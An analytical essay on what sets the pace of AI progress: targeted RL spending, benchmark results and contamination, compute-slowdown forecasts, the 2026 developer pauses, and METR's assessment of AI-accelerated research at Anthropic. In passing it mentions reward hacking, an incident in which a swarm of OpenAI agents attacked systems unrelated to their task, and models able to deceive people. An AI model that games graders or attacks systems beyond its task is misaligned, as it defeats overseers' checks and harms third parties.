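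The size of this effect is unknown because nobody has measured how much of a new model's revenue comes from competitors' customers. But developers' statements suggest that rivalry makes them go faster. On thezvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. According to Khaleej Times' *AI race only speeding up, not slowing down, say industry executives* (2026), Altman has told employees that OpenAI is considering slowing its most advanced work and hopes others will follow. A company that says it would slow down if its competitors did is implying that it goes faster because of them. However, such statements are easy to make, and a company in the lead would benefit if everyone slowed down at once.

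## Do the tasks that attract money fall first?

Developers decide what to spend money on as well as how much to spend, and those choices may affect the order in which AI masters tasks. One possibility is that models become more capable in general, so tasks fall in order of difficulty. Another is that developers pay for progress task by task, so the tasks they pay for fall first. A simple equation covers both:

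log-odds of success = general capability + targeting − difficulty

Targeting means directing money, data or training at a particular task or benchmark. Suppose two tasks are equally difficult, but developers spend heavily on only one. If targeting makes no difference, AI masters both at the same time. If only targeting matters, AI masters the well-funded task and makes no progress on the other until someone funds it too.

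### How developers target a task

Developers often target tasks through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked. The model needs tasks and an environment to act in, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. Each task consists of an instruction and a grader, usually automatic, that scores the attempt. In a copy of the Airbnb website, for example, the task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates.

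Barber and Denain asked 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers about this market. Several said a task costs $200 to $2,000. A copy of a website costs around $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. SemiAnalysis says developers outsource much of this work because it is slow, and puts the 2024 revenue of Scale AI, a data contractor, at more than $1.4 billion.

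In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At $2,000 a task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks. Training on them would cost another $1.2 billion, if the supplier Mechanize is right that each task uses about $2,400 of compute. Both sums are small next to the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on R&D compute in 2026.

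However, money can't buy progress on every task. If every attempt fails, training has no successful attempts to reinforce. The people Barber and Denain spoke to wanted a model to succeed in at least 2% or 3% of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, but at a success rate of 0.1% the chance is only 6%. Targeting therefore works best on tasks that models are already generally capable enough to complete some of the time. For harder tasks, a developer has to buy a series of easier ones that lead up to them.

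One supplier told Barber and Denain that developers look for work that is both valuable and easy to quantify. Developers began with mathematics and coding, and office work such as filing expense reports is now a growing area. The company Prime Intellect offers bounties to people who build environments, including some based on well-known benchmarks.

Targeting can also mean changing the software around a model, often called a harness, which controls what the model sees and remembers.

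### Puzzles that nobody pays AI to solve

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are a useful test case because their puzzles have no commercial value. In ARC-AGI-2, a model works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Scores rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026.

ARC-AGI-3 tests models on simple games without instructions. A model has to discover how each game works and what counts as winning, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The best score was 0.50% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

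The publicity from a high score might explain these gains, but customer demand for puzzle-solving can't. The games behind the official scores are not public, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised solutions. But 25 demonstration games are public, and a developer could build similar ones for training. OpenAI was paying attention to the benchmark. Five weeks before Astra's release, it published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), a study of its models' low scores.

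The study attributed part of the problem to the official harness, which deleted a model's private reasoning after each action and discarded the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's software keeps the reasoning and summarises older material. With that software, the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 38.3% on the public games, compared with 13.3% with the official harness.

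ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, then tested Astra both ways. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with OpenAI's context management. At a lower setting, it scored 99.9% with OpenAI's context management. OpenAI uses the same context management features in ChatGPT and its coding product, so the higher scores are not evidence that it built something specially for the games.

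TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, so a better harness can't account for most of the reported jump. AI can clearly improve very quickly at something customers don't pay for, but we can't tell from the scores whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar games.

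### A coding test that stopped working

Coding attracts far more money than puzzle games, so coding scores should help show whether AI masters well-funded tasks first. For a long time the standard benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults in publicly available Python programs. A model writes a fix, and software tests check it. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

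By then the top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI asked experienced engineers to examine 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests accepted only one way of writing a correct fix, and others checked for features that the problem description didn't mention. If no model could solve any of those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, so the slowdown may have had little to do with the models.

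Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one problem required a setting with a particular name that the problem description did not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that the name came from the program's later release notes. OpenAI then probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and each could reproduce some of the original problems or fixes exactly. All three had been trained on some of the test material, which is called contamination.

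Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the top score had gained in the previous six months. Contamination can happen without deliberate targeting, because developers have good reasons to train on public code. Because faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, SWE-bench Verified can't show whether spending on coding made AI improve faster at coding than at other skills.

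### One general ability or many separate ones?

If general capability drives progress, a model that does well on one benchmark should do well on others. Epoch AI compared how models rank on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds, so a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank in other fields almost as well as in the same field.

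Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* tests this further with principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. The first component accounts for about half the variation, and the benchmarks that contribute most to it all have positive weights. A much weaker second component separates models good at working as agents from those good at vision and mathematics, with Anthropic's Claude models at one end and OpenAI's at the other.

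These results probably overstate how general AI ability is. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. For the component analysis, it also filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which may make benchmarks look more alike than they are.

A strong common factor has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In a deep world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, so a task that nobody targeted improves with the rest. In a contingent world, abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve them together, so a neglected task would not improve. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, because benchmarks mostly cover tasks that developers care about. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall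 of G in AGI*, points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. In AI, spending on many abilities at once could produce those correlations.

Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for a contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. One supplier told Barber and Denain that training on mathematics problems doesn't carry over to other skills as well as other training does. Anthropic's models have since become much better at mathematics, as Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 shows. It isn't known how much Anthropic spent on that improvement.

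A better test would use an unusual task that developers are unlikely to have trained for. EBR-bench comes close. It has models play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, repeatedly to see whether they learn from experience. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported little sign that they did. It also reported a best score of 56% on MirrorCode, which tests whether models can rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. We would expect this contrast if targeting matters, since developers have invested heavily in coding. But learning from experience may be harder, and the results are older than GPT-6 Astra.

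### Agents at work inside OpenAI and Google

Frontier developers have a reason to make AI good at AI research, because better research improves everything they sell. If money alone decided which tasks AI mastered first, AI should be very good at this work by now. The writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) that AI is much worse at it than benchmarks suggest.

OpenAI and Google have published AI agents' success rates on their employees' own tasks, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. Naam used these data to estimate the agents' 80% time horizon, the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time. He got about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, whose figure he had already raised to allow for impossible or ambiguous requests and for errors in the agents' tools.

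For comparison, he used a rule of thumb that five more ECI points double the horizon at 80% success on METR's tasks. The resulting estimates are roughly six hours, or 41 times Google's figure, and nine hours, or 33 times OpenAI's.

Some of this gap may arise because the estimates are based on different kinds of workers. METR's task lengths reflect how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and Naam notes that an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI and Google estimated how long their own experts would take, correcting for a tenfold difference in speed would shrink the gaps to about threefold and fourfold.

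If the gap stayed the same size, it would also matter less than it seems. At 14 ECI points a year, the rule of thumb implies that horizons double every 4.3 months. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so real work would be about 22 months behind the benchmark. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend.

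Whether growth is slow depends on the success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the source of its latest data, reports that agents succeeded at 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. We can draw METR's type of curve through each month's two results, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Implied doubling time |
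|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50% success, the time horizon on real research work grew almost as fast as the horizon on METR's benchmark, which has doubled every three to four months in recent years. At 80% success it hardly grew, because agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, so their success rate now falls less steeply as tasks get longer. The 80% figures are rough because they are extrapolated from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes, but they fit Naam's finding.

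Naam is right that these agents are unreliable, but his argument for slow growth applies to high success rates, not to all of AI research.

OpenAI's data may also understate improvement. As agents get better, researchers may give them harder tasks of the same length, so the success rate rises less than the agents' ability.

Earlier that month, the blogger thezvi had argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that looking only at public models hides how much progress has sped up, citing METR's investigation at Anthropic. His conclusion is very different from Naam's but doesn't refute it, because the speed-up is in an index based on benchmarks, which Naam considers a poor guide to real work. A developer's models could improve faster on benchmarks and still fail often at its employees' tasks.

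OpenAI's success rates for different kinds of work don't match where the money goes either. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Coding has been a main target of training from the start, so if AI mastered targeted tasks first, software work should have one of the highest success rates. The comparison is imperfect because some kinds of task may be shorter than others.

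### Tasks that are cheap to check

Developers mostly pay for training on tasks they can check, so if AI masters well-funded tasks first, the reason may be that they are easy to check rather than that they attract money. Reinforcement learning takes many attempts, and each one needs a score. Rerunning a software test costs almost nothing, but if an expert charged $50 (an invented price) to judge each attempt, judging 64 attempts at a single task would cost $3,200, more than developers usually pay for the task itself.

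Tasks that are easy to check are also the easiest to turn into benchmarks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that most benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained tasks, whereas people at work often disagree about whether somebody did a job well. METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones, quoted in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, starts with automatic scoring. Benchmarks can therefore make AI progress look more general than it is, by leaving out the work on which AI improves most slowly.

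To separate the effect of money from that of ease of checking, we need tasks that are either valuable or easy to check, but not both. ARC-AGI-3 games have no commercial value, but a computer can score them, and AI mastered them quickly. Research judgement is extremely valuable to developers but hard to score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, November 2026) includes more tasks of this kind. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

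Prose is another valuable product that is hard to score. In *AI #196*, thezvi calls AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing. The same post reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. This is one blogger's account, and his view of AI prose is a matter of taste. Still, so many people use AI to write that a lack of demand probably doesn't explain the bad writing. The contrast fits Marcus's suggestion, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), that the latest techniques probably work best in fields such as coding and mathematics, where formal checking is possible.

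Ease of checking doesn't explain every result. OpenAI's agents did better at communication, which a computer can't easily score, than at writing code to run models, which software tests can at least partly check. Automatic graders are also imperfect. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests although some are much better designed. Models can also get a high score without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking, and suppliers need many rounds of revision to prevent it.

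Developers can make some tasks easier to check by paying experts to write a detailed marking guide for another language model to apply, or mathematicians to state a problem in Lean. For GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, OpenAI uses trained reviewers to judge the results, a process it describes as resource-intensive. AI may therefore fail at a task for years mainly because judging the results is expensive, then master it soon after somebody finds a cheap and reliable way to judge them.

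## What happens to the pace if funding slows or developers hold back?

Spending on AI training has grown so steadily since 2020 that past data can't directly show what would happen without that growth. Estimating that requires a model of how computing turns into capability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built one in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, and its main result is that if compute grows half as fast, time horizons also grow half as fast.

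### From compute to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues divide R&D compute into training compute, C, and experimental compute, E. The time horizon, Y, depends on effective compute, with A standing for the efficiency of methods:

Y = F(A × C)

Experiments make the methods more efficient:

yearly growth of A = k × E^λ ÷ A^β

Here k is a constant, λ sets how strongly additional experimental compute speeds up improvement, and β sets how much harder each improvement makes it to find the next one.

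Suppose that experimental compute grows at a steady rate. If methods improve too quickly, A^β outgrows E^λ and improvement slows down. If they improve too slowly, it speeds up. Within months, at recent rates of growth, the two settle into a fixed proportion:

growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. Under these equations, that can happen only if each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. Call that factor 2^γ. Then

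growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments keep the same shares of R&D compute, so both grow at one rate, g. Substituting gives

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × g

With other factors constant, the growth rate of AI time horizons (the length of tasks AI can complete) is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute growth halves, the time it takes horizons to double rises from seven months to 14. Growth here is measured on a logarithmic scale, so halving it means compute grows twofold a year instead of fourfold.

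Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, and an earlier estimate of λ ÷ β for OpenAI is about 0.95. With these numbers, each doubling of R&D compute produces about 0.89 doublings of the time horizon. Roughly half of that gain comes from larger training runs and half from better methods.

### Does compute limit research, or do researchers?

The equation for better methods has no term for researchers, and compute is the only limit in it on the search for those methods. The whole result depends on this assumption, which rules out a "software-only singularity", where AI systems do the research and improve themselves ever faster without extra hardware.

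Including human researchers in the model changes the result little. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues give researchers about two thirds of the weight in finding better methods and experimental compute one third. Halving compute growth then lowers time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so a seven-month doubling time becomes 12.7 months instead of 14. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff has grown only 1.6-fold a year, much more slowly than its compute, and because compute still contributes directly through training runs. If a shortage of money slows hiring too, time-horizon growth falls by the full 50%.

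AI systems that do research could change the pace much more than human researchers could, because their number can grow far faster than a company's staff. METR's investigation at Anthropic offers some evidence for this. According to KSL, a news outlet in Utah, METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier.

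A doubling in the pace of progress is hard to fit into the model. If training compute normally supplies half of progress, and its contribution stayed the same, progress in methods must have become three times as fast. Experimental compute would then have had to grow three times as fast as before. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, and tripling that exponential rate would mean 64-fold growth a year (4 × 4 × 4).

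METR also found no shortage of computing or data holding Anthropic back. Computing may still be important, since Anthropic was paying extra for short-term capacity in the same months, which may have prevented a shortage. METR cautioned that it might be overstating the acceleration, which may apply only to well-specified tasks. Still, a fixed link between compute growth and progress looks much less certain than it did in 2025.

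### Testing the model on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether extra training compute always has the same proportional effect. Like Ho and colleagues, they compared models of different sizes within the same family, using Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They inferred most of the models' time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. For Llama, they also measured some directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

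They then fitted a single slope to 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906) over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute. All sizes of Llama 3.1 were trained on the same text, which made the largest one less efficient than it could have been. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

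The points still bend a little at the top, which may mean that extra compute brings smaller gains at larger scale. A curve that allows for this fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. In the forecast based on that curve, a slowdown in compute delays AI's ability to do week-long tasks by seven years instead of two.

This is reasonable evidence that training compute has a steady effect, though two families are a small sample. It doesn't show whether research slows when developers have less compute for experiments, which is the more doubtful half of the model.

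### A forecast that has already aged

Whitfill and colleagues forecast a slowdown using OpenAI's spending plan to 2030, as The Information reported it in September 2025, and assuming that computing would keep getting cheaper at its past rate. They projected that OpenAI's compute would grow about as fast as before until 2028 and then more slowly. Compared with the trend, this would delay AI's reaching 50% success on month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033, and 80% success by seven years.

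A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the doublings needed to reach them fall in the slow period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the time horizon doubles every seven months for three years and every 28 months after that. A milestone seven doublings away would take 88 months instead of 49, a delay of just over three years. One nine doublings away would take 144 months instead of 63, a delay of nearly seven years.

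The date of 2033 now looks too late, even if the model is right. The task length on METR's tracker reached 16 hours in May 2026, 3.4 doublings short of a working month. At the old pace of seven months per doubling, AI would reach a working month in spring 2028, about when the slowdown was due to begin. The forecast for 80% success has held up better because, from three hours in April 2026, about half of the remaining doublings would still fall after the start of 2028.

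The spending plan is also out of date. If press reports are right, OpenAI's annualised revenue has more than tripled since 2025, so it can probably afford to keep compute growing for longer than it planned that year.

### What if budgets stop growing?

A funding slowdown would reduce the pace of AI progress more if better methods depend on compute. The table uses the growth rates since 2020 (spending 3.5-fold a year, operations per dollar 1.43-fold, methods threefold) and assumes that time horizons grow in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. It starts with time horizons doubling every seven months.

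| Growth in spending | Doubling time if methods keep improving anyway | Doubling time if methods depend on compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold a year, as before | 7 months | 7 months |
| 1.87-fold a year (half the rate) | 9 months | 11 months |
| None | 13 months | 31 months |

The right-hand column follows Whitfill and colleagues. With flat budgets, compute grows only because chips get cheaper, at 22% of its former rate, and everything else slows in proportion. In the middle column, researchers keep finding better methods at the same pace even though their computing for experiments hardly grows. The truth probably lies between the two, but their figures differ by a factor of more than two, so any forecast of the pace after a funding crash is very uncertain.

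Progress would also continue, but more slowly each year. Suppose that R&D compute stopped growing and that β is 1, meaning that experiments with a fixed amount of compute add the same absolute gain in efficiency every year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that methods had been improving about 3.5-fold a year. On these assumptions, time horizons would rise by about 45% in the first year and 22% in the second, after growing 3.3-fold a year before the freeze.

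### When would money, power or chips run out?

In early 2025, a common argument was that the drivers of AI progress could continue until about 2028 and would then run into several limits at roughly the same time, most likely between 2028 and 2032.

Money was one limit on the pace. The largest technology companies were already spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres for training runs in 2028. Another tenfold increase would cost hundreds of billions, more than any of these companies earned in a year, and a further tenfold increase would cost trillions. Spending reached the hundreds of billions sooner than this argument suggested, since four companies planned to spend about $725 billion on all their long-lived assets in 2026. If that total kept growing at the 77% planned for that year, it would pass $2 trillion in 2028. Investors would probably pay for that only if AI revenue kept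 growing very quickly.

Electricity supply may be harder to expand, because that requires building power plants. Even if sales of AI chips stayed at their early 2025 level, the chips would use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028. Ten times as many chips would use 40%, unless they became more efficient.

Chip production has a similar limit. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactured all the leading AI chips but used most of its advanced capacity for mobile phones. It could make about five times as many AI chips by switching production, but a 50-fold increase would require an enormous building programme. Very large training runs may also be limited by the time chips spend waiting for signals from one another.

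No one knows any of these ceilings precisely, but fast growth limits how far an error in estimating a ceiling shifts the date of reaching it. Spending that grows 3.5-fold a year rises tenfold in 22 months, so someone who underestimates the affordable budget by a factor of ten is wrong about the date by less than two years.

Growth in R&D compute could also slow before growth in total computing does, because serving customers uses the same chips. Matt Swalley of the data-storage company Vdura told Khaleej Times that running models for users would make up 90% of AI workloads by 2030. If R&D took half of a developer's computing today (an invented figure) and a tenth in 2030, total computing would have to grow fivefold just to keep R&D compute level. Swalley's company sells storage for such systems, and he was describing the whole industry, so his figure may not apply to frontier developers,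 though they also have to divide their chips between serving customers and training the next model.

### Developers that held back in 2026

Developers can also slow down while they still have money. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to do so. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He argued that if slowing down gave developers "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, they could use the time to make the models much safer.

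Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day. Actual restraint has been more limited. Later that month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gives no figure.

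Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were following them.

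Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research aimed at making future models more capable, though safety research is exempt.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining or will see when it begins. It still accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic disclosed one of more than a month in its stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Sales hardly suffered in the meantime. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more models in November.

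Anthropic's six-week delay didn't depend on what its competitors did. According to Tech Trenches, its pledge in June had applied only if every competitor slowed down too. An unconditional delay is stronger evidence that a company will give up some of its lead, though six weeks is a small sacrifice.

### How much time does a delay buy?

Six weeks without pretraining probably delays AI progress by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated this delay using a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He looked at two milestones: AI that can fully automate AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

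| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period, from January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In the model, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is so small because other research continues during the delay. UA.News reports that Amodei acknowledged Anthropic had continued smaller-scale research, but he expected this to make up for only part of the lost time.

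A waiting period can slow progress more because it applies to each new model. But researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait, so the total delay is shorter than the sum of the waits. Lifland's figures are medians with very wide uncertainty, and he generously assumed that the longer waiting period would cover every small improvement.

Amodei wants Congress to impose the 60- to 90-day period on all frontier developers. By Lifland's estimates, even that would gain at most five months. To gain a full year, developers would immediately have to halve the rate of progress if a dangerous capability is one year away on the present trend, or cut it by a third if the capability is two years away.

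In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, halving the rate of progress requires halving the growth of R&D compute. Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, so it could still double each year under that limit. The company's existing contracts for the next year already come to 1.8 times its current spending, so it could buy little more. Lifland favours directly capping the compute that developers use for AI research. Such a cap would fit the model better than postponing one training run, because developers could continue their experiments during the delay.

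A delay can also hurt a company far more than it slows the field. Since early 2024, the median lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index has lasted seven weeks, so postponing a model by six weeks can easily lose a company first place. The best available score might hardly change, because a competitor's model would soon pass the old record anyway.

### The case against slowing down

The most common objection to slowing down is that China would catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei himself calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead, while one or two years would use up all of it.

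Lifland concludes that America can't slow down for long without an international agreement. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, so he wants American developers to pause as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, believes that the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that there are other ways to hold China back.

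This disagreement is partly about how followers make progress. Chinese developers will slow down when American ones do if they depend heavily on copying American models, but if they can keep up the same speed on their own, each month of American delay will narrow the gap by a month. Open models' four-month lag behind closed ones doesn't show which is true, because followers have always had an advancing leader to learn from.

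Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, endorsed Amodei's appeal but doubted that research itself would slow. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he said companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would delay use and sales, but not what developers can do internally. Anthropic similarly held back Mythos from February to June 2026, and Amodei later said the company probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead as a result.

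Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, said in October that developers could add safety features to existing systems without slowing down, Khaleej Times reported. If he is right, slowing down would give up progress without making AI safer. Amodei counters that safety work needs time with the newest models, because earlier ones couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks well enough to be worth studying.

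### Agreements so far

Governments have shown little interest in limiting the pace. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese side called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook".

On 29 September, the White House published an accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its safety commitments as voluntary. At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December and committed to minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). CNA's summary includes no limit on how quickly they may develop new models. The accord could still slow them slightly if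 auditors find problems that take time to fix.

Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, reported in September that the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks. In October, Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that leading developers might be close to a pact to slow down. No such pact seems to have been in force at the end of November, when OpenAI complained that it was making safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards.

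OpenAI and Anthropic have so far proposed different kinds of limit. Anthropic wants a fixed wait before developers use a new model for research. OpenAI wants developers to stop at successive capability thresholds until they can show that their safeguards are good enough. It suggests defining the thresholds with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other tests. It has begun to publish its own perplexity results. If competitors did the same, outsiders could see more easily whether anyone was slowing down.

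### What can a short pause show?

A six-week delay is too short to show up clearly in the ECI. At 14 points a year, six weeks of progress is 1.6 points, and an ordinary gap between two records can easily last six weeks. The delay also affects a model that Anthropic has not yet trained, so any effect on public scores will come well after January 2027. METR's data on Anthropic end in late October, before the delay began, so they can't show its effect either.

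Anthropic's internal data could be more informative. If its existing models kept improving at the usual rate from November to January, progress over a few months must come mainly from later training and better methods, not from new pretraining. If improvement slowed noticeably, large pretraining runs would matter more than they do in Lifland's model, and his estimate of two or three days would be far too low.

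The months after a pause would show whether the lost time is permanent. If AI progress follows the random walk that Farmer and Lafond used for technology costs, a setback lowers every later point on the path, so AI would stay six weeks behind. But if researchers use the pause to prepare better experiments, Anthropic could return to its old trend line. The two outcomes differ by only 1.6 points, so a forecaster would need a much longer pause or several short ones to tell them apart.

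Even clear evidence of how a pause affects progress would be of little use in predicting the effects of a funding crisis. During a pause, a developer keeps its staff and continues to receive new chips, and it can use both as soon as it resumes. A developer that loses funding cancels orders and stops hiring, so it has less to work with afterwards.

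## Does AI help with AI research make money matter less?

If AI systems can do AI research, a developer may be able to progress faster without a larger budget. The model by Whitfill and colleagues doesn't include this possibility. The best evidence on whether it is happening is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

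METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Their work was equivalent to that of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and included interviews with about 15 Anthropic employees. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but received free tokens, which it mostly used to analyse the data.

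In return, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledges the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

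METR's main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Weighing all the evidence, most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them. They guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

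### How firm is the doubling?

The 95% interval covers the statistical error for only one method of analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other developers gives 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of the acceleration is a measurement error. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.9 could be closer to the truth.

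The estimate also depends on models that outsiders can't test. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had put the speed-up at 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of those models, which finished training between July and October.

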